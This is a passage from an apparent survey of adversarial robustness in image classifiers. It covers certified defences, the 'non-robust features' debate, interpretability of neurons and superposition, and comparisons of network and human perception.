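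When the denoiser misjudges how much noise an image contains, its output differs from the images the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to tolerate these errors and reports the best certified accuracy up to that time on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Another type of certificate needs only a single run of the network. If a classifier's scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most L in the Euclidean norm, the certified radius is

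(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2).

The factor √2 appears because a change to the image can raise one score while lowering the other. Smoothing relies on the same principle, since averaging over noise limits how fast the vote can change.

Every standard ResNet-50 has a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its exact value. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper limit, which is usually far too high to be useful. If the layers in each residual block have a constant of 1, the shortcut raises the block's limit to 2, and the limit for ResNet-50's sixteen blocks is 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A lead of 10 points would then guarantee a radius of only about 0.0001.

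Researchers therefore design layers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Many use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of the input vector. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to make the weights orthogonal. The first adds a training penalty that pushes the weights towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. The second computes orthogonal weights from unconstrained parameters. The third restricts the optimiser to steps that keep the weights orthogonal. Training also has to favour a large gap between the correct class's score and the next highest score, because even with a bounded Lipschitz constant, a small gap guarantees the prediction only against very small input changes.

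In a CIFAR-10 example from Brau and colleagues, a standard ResNet-56 scores the correct class 10.2 above the next class, but moving the image about 0.07 towards the decision boundary removes that lead. For a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the lead shrinks slowly enough to guarantee that no change smaller than 0.24 alters the predicted class.

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues scaled to 2 billion parameters, has the best ImageNet results of this type. It has no convolutions. The team proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. The table compares it with LiResNet and BRONet, two earlier bounded networks, and with Cohen's smoothed ResNet-50.

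| Classifier | Euclidean radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, with generated training images | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothed ResNet-50 | 1 | 57% | 37% |

A radius of 36/255 is very small, allowing a change of one brightness level in at most 1,296 of the 150,528 colour values. At this radius, LipNeXt certifies only half a point more than BRONet, which has 86 million parameters, though LipNeXt used no generated images. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt improves greatly on LiResNet but remains well behind the smoothed ResNet-50 of 2019. However, its certificates are deterministic and take a single run.

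### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If a classifier confidently calls a husky a malamute, it can have a valid certificate for "malamute". Certified accuracy excludes such cases by comparing answers with the labels, but a user can't make that comparison for a new, unlabelled photograph.

The guarantee also covers only changes up to a given size in the stated norm, which usually excludes rotations and fog. A missing certificate does not prove that an adversarial example exists, because the mathematical bound may be too conservative.

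The software can also be wrong even if the theorem is right. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of GloRo, a method for training and certifying bounded networks, uncovered exploitable flaws in its reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified a network as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that radius.

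Many programs calculate a layer's Lipschitz constant by a method that approaches the true value from below. If they stop too early, the constant is too small and the certified radius too large. Rounding can cause similar errors, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers to save time, so whether its bound is valid depends partly on how well its weights stay orthogonal despite the rounding.

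## Looking inside the networks at the features they use

Some researchers study features, the properties of an image that a network responds to, such as a curved edge, fur or a pattern too faint for people to see. They have found that many adversarial perturbations change patterns that help to classify photographs. The tools they have developed to interpret a network's internal signals reveal some clear features, but several of these tools have done poorly in reliability tests.

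### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether adversarial perturbations carry real information about the classes. They built new training sets as follows:

1. Take a training image, for example of a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Find a small perturbation that makes a standard network classify the image as a cat.
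3. Save the altered image with the label "cat".
4. After doing this for every training image, train a new network on the results and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, because a perturbed image of a dog still looks like a dog. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation had a Euclidean norm of 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness levels per colour value if spread evenly.

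The team chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, a dog can receive any label, so the visible animal is almost useless for predicting the label. With fixed targets, all dogs receive the same wrong label, such as "frog". A network that learned to recognise the visible animals would then label real dogs as frogs and score close to zero on the test. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images, including those of Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones.

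| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on either dataset. The new networks did far better, although the only useful information in their training images was in perturbations that people can hardly see. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that photographs contain patterns that strongly predict the class but that people can't perceive, and that standard networks learn to use them.

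### Robust and non-robust features

In the team's definition, a feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose that there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if its average agreement with the label is positive:

E[y f(x)] > 0.

It is robustly useful if the agreement stays positive after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation δ for each image:

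E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on unmodified images, but an attacker can make it misleading with small changes to the input. Standard training favours any feature that predicts the label, robust or not.

In Tsipras's artificial example, the most accurate classifier had to use many weak, fragile features. A single fragile feature can also make the most accurate classifier sensitive to small changes if the feature varies little within each class. Suppose a measure of body shape averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1, and a measure of a faint texture averages +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Shape alone gives the right answer 84% of the time and texture alone 98%. If the two vary independently, the best classifier weights each measure by its mean divided by its variance, which is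 1 for shape and 40 for texture. A typical dog then scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, where any positive score means "dog". Lowering the texture measure by 0.2 reduces the score to 1 − 4 = −3, which changes the answer to "cat". Lowering the shape measure by the same amount would reduce the score only to 4.8.

Ilyas's team proved, for a general version of this problem, that adversarial training makes the classifier less sensitive to directions like the texture measure, even though those directions help it classify clean images.

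The team also tried to remove non-robust features from the training images. For each image, they recorded the activations entering the final layer of an adversarially trained network. They then altered an unrelated training image by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations. The resulting image keeps the features that the robust network uses, and whatever remains of the starting image is unrelated to the label.

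A new network given only standard training on these images was accurate on the normal test set and somewhat resistant to attacks. When the team made the images with a standard network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training data therefore affects robustness even when the architecture and training method stay the same.

Non-robust features could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn the same patterns. The team made a fixed-target training set with a standard ResNet-50 and used it to train five architectures. The better an architecture learned from this set, the more often adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 also fooled ordinary networks of that architecture.

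### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the work, along with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the experiments with mislabelled images. The dispute was therefore mainly about what the results mean.

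Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, argued that visible features might explain part of the result for random targets. A small perturbation can make a dog look very slightly more catlike, and a network could learn from this trace when the visible animal is otherwise unrelated to the label. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test images after training on the random-target set, compared with 63.3% for the full network, so robust features explain at least some of the accuracy. On the fixed-target set it reached only 6.81%, which is below chance. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the fixed-target experiment.

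Goh's comment *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) showed that a feature can meet the definition of "non-robust" merely because it mixes a robust, useful signal with a fragile, useless one. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their definition allows this, but replied that such mixtures cannot explain the fixed-target result. An attack would reverse only the useless part, so the new network would link the useful part to the wrong class and fail on the test images.

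In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful features. His attack pushes an image towards a wrong class for one ResNet-18 while keeping ten other ResNet-18s on the correct class. This removes changes that would affect networks generally and leaves those that exploit one network's peculiarities. The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, using fixed targets and a maximum-norm budget of 8/255.

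| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary test images after training on the altered images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Agreement with the shifted labels after the same training | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to give pictures of each class the next class's label, as a person would. Such examples are "bugs", meaning faults in one particular network. Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data has no fragile patterns. He trained a ResNet-18 to tell almost completely black images from almost completely white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A classifier could in principle withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every value, but once the network had fitted the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip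 its answer on almost every test image.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they did not mean to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their main point was that fixing faults in networks will not be enough as long as networks also learn useful but fragile patterns. They added that Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of transfer, because his examples do not transfer and a new network learns nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction between the two kinds of adversarial example, calling those that do not directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs".

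In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even without perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, then collected the 18,768 training images that it misclassified. He labelled them with the network's wrong answers and trained a new ResNet-18 on them alone. The new network scored 49.7% on the test set. Wallace considers all these experiments forms of distillation, in which one network learns by copying another's answers.

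The original team accepted the comparison but argued that it supports their view. If a half-trained network labels a horse on grass "frog" because frogs often appear against green backgrounds, the wrong label still teaches a useful association. They also pointed out that a new network trained on Nakkiran's images does not recover what the attacked network learned, even though the labels on those images also match the attacked network's answers. Wallace's result shows that wrong labels can carry useful features, but it does not explain how a tiny perturbation could supply them. The fixed-target experiment remains the best evidence that some of these features are imperceptible.

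Nakkiran drew a practical consequence from that experiment. An attacker could imperceptibly perturb every CIFAR-10 training image towards a class chosen by a fixed rule while leaving the labels correct. Based on the original figures, a network trained on these images would give the attacker's intended wrong answer for 43.7% of ordinary test images.

### Reading single neurons

The experiments with mislabelled images show that imperceptible features exist, but not what those features are. Researchers often examine a network's neurons to find out what it responds to. In a convolutional network, a neuron usually means one channel of a layer, and its activation at a position is the number it computes there.

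Feature visualisation creates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. A program starts from random noise and follows the gradient to raise that neuron's activation. Salvatore's team sampled perceptual manifolds in a similar way, but raised the probability of a class instead. Researchers usually add constraints that keep the image smooth, because it may otherwise look like noise.

In 2017, David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, an automatic method for matching neurons to concepts. It uses photographs in which people have marked objects, parts, materials and other concepts pixel by pixel. For each neuron, the method finds the regions with the highest 0.5% of its activations and compares them with the regions marked for each concept. It divides the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover. The neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the result exceeds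 4%. This threshold is low, so a "lamp detector" may miss many lamps and respond to other things.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the connections between neurons, mainly in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in a layer's activations, or weighted combinations of neurons. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can read as small algorithms. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

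Their main example is a family of neurons that detect curves. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries at one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Nobody told the network to look for curves, since its training used only class labels. Olah and his co-authors gave seven kinds of evidence:

- Feature visualisation produces curves.
- The ImageNet images that most strongly activate the neurons contain curves at the expected orientation.
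- The neurons respond to artificial drawings of curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- When researchers rotate an image, one neuron's response fades as that of the next one in the family rises.
- The weights leading into the neurons describe a plausible method of detecting curves.
- Later neurons use the curve detectors to recognise circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
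- People can set the weights of a similar detector by hand.

A curve detector receives signals from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer through a 5 by 5 grid of weights. When the earlier detector has the same orientation, the large positive weights in this grid form a curve. The later detector therefore responds most when the earlier one detects short pieces of curve at each point along a longer curve. *Curve Circuits* (2021) tested this understanding by building an artificial network from scratch. Its hand-made neurons approximated the responses of the real ones over a range of curve radii and orientations.

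*Curve Detectors* examines one of these neurons, 3b:379, more closely. It is active in only 11% of cases. Nick Cammarata, one of the paper's authors, sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves, but strong activations are rare. When the team weighted each case by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%. The team attribute the rest to subtle curves that Cammarata missed and to noise. This is plausible, because further analysis revealed faint curves in many of the images he had marked as unrelated, but there is still some doubt about what the weak activations mean.

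The same neuron is also fragile. Simple drawings of curves could raise its activation to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, yet barely perceptible changes in a drawing's angle or curvature shifted the activation by several standard deviations. The team found similar fragility in other families of neurons, some as early as the second layer. A neuron can therefore have a meaning people understand and still be easy for an attacker to manipulate.

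### Testing the tools

An explanation can look convincing without describing what the network does. Saliency maps, for example, are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most for an answer. The simplest kind shows how large the gradient of the class score is at each pixel. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two sanity checks for such maps. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change greatly in both cases.

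Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions using a late layer's activations, passed the checks with random weights. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back to the image, produced nearly the same map when the later layers had random weights. Its maps look sharp largely because they trace edges in the photograph, much as a simple edge detector would. A map that fails the checks is weak evidence of what the network has learned, though passing them does not prove that a map is right.

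Feature visualisation can mislead too. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2023 that someone can alter a network so that its visualisations show arbitrary pictures while its behaviour on photographs stays almost the same. One of their methods adds a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from the unnatural images produced during visualisation. The circuit passes on the neuron's normal signal for photographs, but substitutes a signal that leads to the chosen picture when it detects an unnatural image. The team also found that unaltered networks process visualisations quite differently from photographs. Visualisation shows what can activate a neuron, so researchers need real images to check what usually activates it.

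In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested whether such tools help people find a fault that is known to be there. They planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when an image contains a chosen trigger, and behave normally otherwise. Each trigger was either a small patch such as a smiley face, a change in the style of the whole image, or an ordinary object such as a fork.

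Sixteen tools that highlight important pixels often failed to point to the trigger, even on images that contained it. Other methods, such as feature visualisation, generate images from the network alone. People looked at these images and tried to pick the trigger for each trojan in ResNet-50 from eight options. With the best single method, they chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Finding an unknown fault would be harder, because nobody could supply a list that includes the right answer.

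### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and his co-authors describe one in InceptionV1, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its visualisations show whiskers, fur and shiny metal separately, so the neuron does not seem to detect a property that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

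Olah's team suspected that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The features then correspond to overlapping directions instead of single neurons. This works because most features are absent from most images, so few interfere at any time.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It is a small network that describes a layer's activations h as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

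h ≈ b + a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + … + a_k f_k.

Each f_i is a direction, a_i is the strength of that feature in the image, and b is a constant. Training minimises the difference between the two sides while keeping most strengths at zero, either by penalising a large total strength or by allowing only a fixed number of features to be active. The dictionary usually has several times as many features as the layer has channels.

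Cammarata's team had noticed gaps in the range of orientations that InceptionV1's curve detectors cover. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps in this range and are not apparent from single neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. These results support the idea that features are directions in activation space, though the autoencoders may miss some features or divide them differently from the network.

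### Superposition as a cause of adversarial examples

Superposition could make a network vulnerable because features with overlapping directions affect one another. Suppose that a later layer measures feature j by projecting the activations onto its direction v_j, which has length 1. The result is

a_j + sum over i ≠ j of a_i (v_j · v_i).

The first term is the strength of the feature itself, and the sum is interference from all the other features. The dot product v_j · v_i is zero when the two feature directions are at right angles and grows as they overlap.

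Suppose the direction for "cat ear" overlaps with 200 other directions by 0.05 each. If an ordinary photograph contains five of those features at strength 1, they add 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, which the network can cancel by subtracting a constant. If an attacker instead activates all 200 at strength 0.1, the interference is 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real cat ear would produce. An attacker can do this at every layer. The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow's linear argument, with features in place of pixels.

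Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in toy models that compress 100 artificial features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. These models store more features when the features are rarer. They trained 30 models at different levels of rarity and attacked each with perturbations of 10% of the input's length. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dipped where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

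Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the number of features a toy model stored. In one comparison, features interfered with each other about twice as much on average in the standard model as in the robust one. Some robust models resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

Gorton and Lewis then studied ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. They could not measure superposition directly because nobody knows the true features of such a network. As a proxy, they used the error of sparse autoencoders in reconstructing the activations, assuming that more tightly packed features are harder to separate. With the same number of active features allowed, the error was lower for more robust networks. Attacks also activated more features. In the last stage, a clean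 image activated 126 features on average and an image attacked with PGD activated 351, although FGSM hardly changed the number.

For ResNet-18, the experiment therefore shows only that adversarial training changes a proxy for superposition. The researchers could not reduce superposition in a real network and test whether the network became more robust. The lower reconstruction error could have another cause, though they knew of none. Robust networks have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and if their activations also vary in fewer directions, those activations would be easier to reconstruct regardless of how the features overlap. The paper also gives the widths of the network's four stages as 256 to 2,048 channels, which match ResNet-50 rather than ResNet-18, whose stages have 64 to 512.

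### Predicting the shape of an attack

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used superposition to predict which perturbations an attack will find. They began with an artificial task in which a model receives evidence for k classes, compresses it into m numbers and names the class with the most evidence. If w_c is the direction from which the model reads class c, the best attack from class s to class t should change the evidence for each class c in proportion to

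w_c · (w_t − w_s).

Suppose three classes are stored in two dimensions, with w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1). If w_3 points halfway between them, the formula gives 0, so an attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3. If w_3 is (1, −1)/√2, the formula gives −1.41, so the attack strongly lowers the evidence for class 3, even though it seems unrelated to that class.

The perturbations found by PGD matched the prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random perturbations score about 0. When the model had as many dimensions as classes, it stored each class at a right angle to the others, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% to 11.1% as the number of classes rose from two to eight.

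The experiments also suggest why attacks transfer between models. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, separately trained models arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations forced the models into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Ilyas's team attribute transfer to shared patterns in the data, and Stevinson's team add an explanation of how such patterns could produce shared weaknesses inside networks. Unlike Ilyas's team, they hold that the same feature can be robust or fragile, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide between classes.

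The team then studied image classifiers, mainly vision transformers but also ResNet-50. They inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, before the final scores to force the class directions to overlap. For each successful attack, they compared the predicted effect on the other classes with how the perturbation actually changed each class's score. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Its figures for the transformer's accuracy under attack use a perturbation budget of 2/255.

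| Width of the bottleneck | Mean overlap, ResNet-50 | Correlation with prediction, ResNet-50 | Correlation with prediction, transformer | Clean accuracy, transformer | Accuracy under attack, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

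When the bottleneck is narrow, the overlap between classes predicts the side effects of an attack well. For example, when an attack made the transformer classify a truck as a car, it also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The same holds for ResNet-50, whose clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2% at every bottleneck width, so poor accuracy alone does not explain the pattern.

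Widening the transformer's bottleneck, however, reduced the overlap between its class directions from 0.61 to 0.12 but raised its accuracy under attack by only 2.3 points. Overlap in the last layer therefore helps explain which classes an attack affects, but it cannot be the main reason the attack succeeds. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

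Results for the standard ImageNet networks are consistent with this. ResNet-18 has to fit 1,000 class directions into the 512 dimensions of its final feature layer, so some must overlap. ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions in that layer, enough to keep all 1,000 at right angles, yet its robust accuracy at 4/255 is still 0%. Its class directions may overlap anyway, because training often leaves much of a layer's capacity unused, and features in earlier layers may also interfere. Stevinson's bottleneck changes only the end of the network, so the effect of reducing superposition throughout a ResNet-50 remains unknown.

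## Comparing the networks' judgments with people's

People still recognise photographs after small changes that fool a standard ResNet-50, so they and the network probably rely on different properties of an image. In one test of this, researchers show both of them images made so that shape and texture conflict. A standard ResNet-50 mostly follows texture, while people mostly follow shape, although researchers dispute what this means. Adversarial perturbations also influence people, but far less than they influence the network. Networks trained to resist these perturbations respond to small changes more like people do, but still disagree with people about many unusual images.

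### Shape against texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer to repaint pictures of one object with the surface texture of another. One picture shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. People see a cat, but a standard ResNet-50 labels the picture "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

The team made 1,280 of these images from the same 16 broad classes as Geirhos's earlier noise experiments. They used only source pictures that ResNet-50 and three other networks had classified correctly. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked one of 16 icons. The noise pattern limits further processing in the brain, which makes the comparison fairer to a network that processes each image in a single pass.

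The score is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The score leaves out answers that match neither, which were common because many of the images were hard to recognise.

A network can do well on ImageNet without using the overall shape of objects. One altered ResNet-50, whose features each cover at most 9 by 9 pixels, reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy. Researchers therefore removed texture as a clue by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting, a method that also improved ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-C. After training on the repainted pictures, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0% top-5 accuracy on them, but the altered network reached only 10.0%.

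Training on the repainted pictures raised ResNet-50's share of shape choices from 22% to 81%. The architecture was the same, so the original network's preference for texture came largely from its training images. The new network was also more accurate under almost every distortion tested, except blur. Its top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.18%, compared with 76.13% for the original network, but training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the ordinary photographs gave 76.72%.

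### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the experiment. The supposed texture also includes colour and pieces of outline. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives a network more evidence for the texture class. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

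Burgert's team removed one cue at a time instead of making two compete. They chose 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and altered each one in four ways. Cutting a photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares destroys the object's overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up its parts. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduces texture, and conversion to grey removes colour. Twenty people saw the images for 0.2 seconds each and chose a name from a written list. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

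| | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
| CLIP, transformer version | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape (the form of an object's parts) and that better training reduces this reliance. The modern version of ResNet-50 used the training recipe of Wightman and colleagues, so two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly in which cues they rely on.

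The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable, because the alterations differ in strength. By the team's measures, a nearly identical filter left about half the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The team also chose most of the photographs from those a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently.

The two studies also define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count many bottles side by side as a "bottle texture", even though each bottle has a shape, whereas Burgert's team would count the form of a single bottle as shape. Their results are therefore compatible. A standard ResNet-50 can classify images by small repeated patterns when these conflict with the outline, and still recognise most objects after a filter smooths their surfaces.

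Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the original images. They asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in them, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. People agreed fairly well about the shapes (0.73) but poorly about the textures (0.29). The shape-bias score can also hide large differences in accuracy, because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

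How strongly convolutional networks prefer texture also depends heavily on which answers are permitted. With all of ImageNet's labels available, the networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, a shape share of 16%. With a restricted list, they named the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%, a shape share of 40%. Researchers still use the original test, for example in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which reports that generative models favour shape more than traditional convolutional networks do.

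### Whether small perturbations affect people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people perturbed images for about 0.07 seconds each. In each session, people chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbation pushed ten networks at once towards the wrong class. Each network had a first layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. Pixel values could change by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, eight times the usual limit of 4. The changes were visible, but people with unlimited time could generally still recognise the object.

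Any visible noise can make a picture harder to recognise, so the team also tested each perturbation flipped upside down. The flipped version changed the predictions of two other networks, one of them a ResNet-50, on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright attacks succeeded on 57 to 89%. Most people were also less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one (22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage).

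In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attack's target more often than chance in all three groups, which a loss of image quality alone would not explain.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report the size of the effect for an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people. The upright perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% interval) compared with the flipped one. They then used budgets of 2 to 16 levels and let people look for as long as they liked. For example, people might see two versions of a picture of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and choose the more catlike one.

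With a budget of 2 levels, people chose the version that the networks favoured in 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it in 85.3%. Averaged over all four budgets, people's preference was about 6 percentage points above chance. The effect was reliable across 389 participants, but it was a slight bias in a forced choice. People made few errors when asked to classify single images, even at 16 levels.

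Agreement between people and networks can also result from an experiment's design. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people can often anticipate which label a machine will give an adversarial image, even one that looks like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the evidence and ran five further experiments. They found that people often made educated guesses based on superficial clues, such as colour, and the few answer choices. When the team controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance.

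### Perturbations made with robust networks

Perturbations made with an adversarially trained network affect people's judgments much more than those made with a standard network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with adversarially trained versions. They used each network to alter photographs from nine animal categories, then showed people each result for 0.2 seconds.

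Perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 30 changed about 90% of people's answers when they were generated with a robust ResNet-50, but had very little effect when generated with the standard network. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target category within the same limit did not have this effect, so the direction of a change matters for people as well as for networks.

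These changes are much larger than those in the usual attacks. A Euclidean norm of 30, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 20 brightness levels, five times the 4/255 limit. Perturbations had to be about twice as strong to mislead people as often as they misled a second robust network. Robust networks are therefore still more sensitive than people, though both respond to some of the same changes.

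Researchers can also test for differences between images that have little effect on a network's response. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from random noise and altered it until a chosen layer responded almost exactly as it did to a photograph. They call the result a model metamer. If the network is insensitive only to differences that people also disregard, people should be able to recognise the photographed object in the metamer.

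People recognised metamers from late layers of a standard ResNet-50 at close to chance, although the network gave these images the same label as the photographs. Training the network on repainted pictures did not make its metamers easier to recognise, so the preference for texture does not explain the mismatch. Adversarial training made them much easier to recognise, though still harder than photographs. In a similar comparison, *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found that people were better at classifying images that a robust ResNet-50 responds to alike than images made in the same way with a standard one.

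More robust networks did not reliably match people's judgments more closely. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.31) between robustness and how well people recognised the metamers, and it was not statistically significant.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers on images designed to make them give conflicting classifications. Two were convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two were transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). ResNet-101, the most similar of the four to ResNet-50, has 71.0% clean accuracy and 42.2% robust accuracy at 4/255.

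For each image, the team picked two networks and gave each a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. They then looked for an image x that minimises

−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x),

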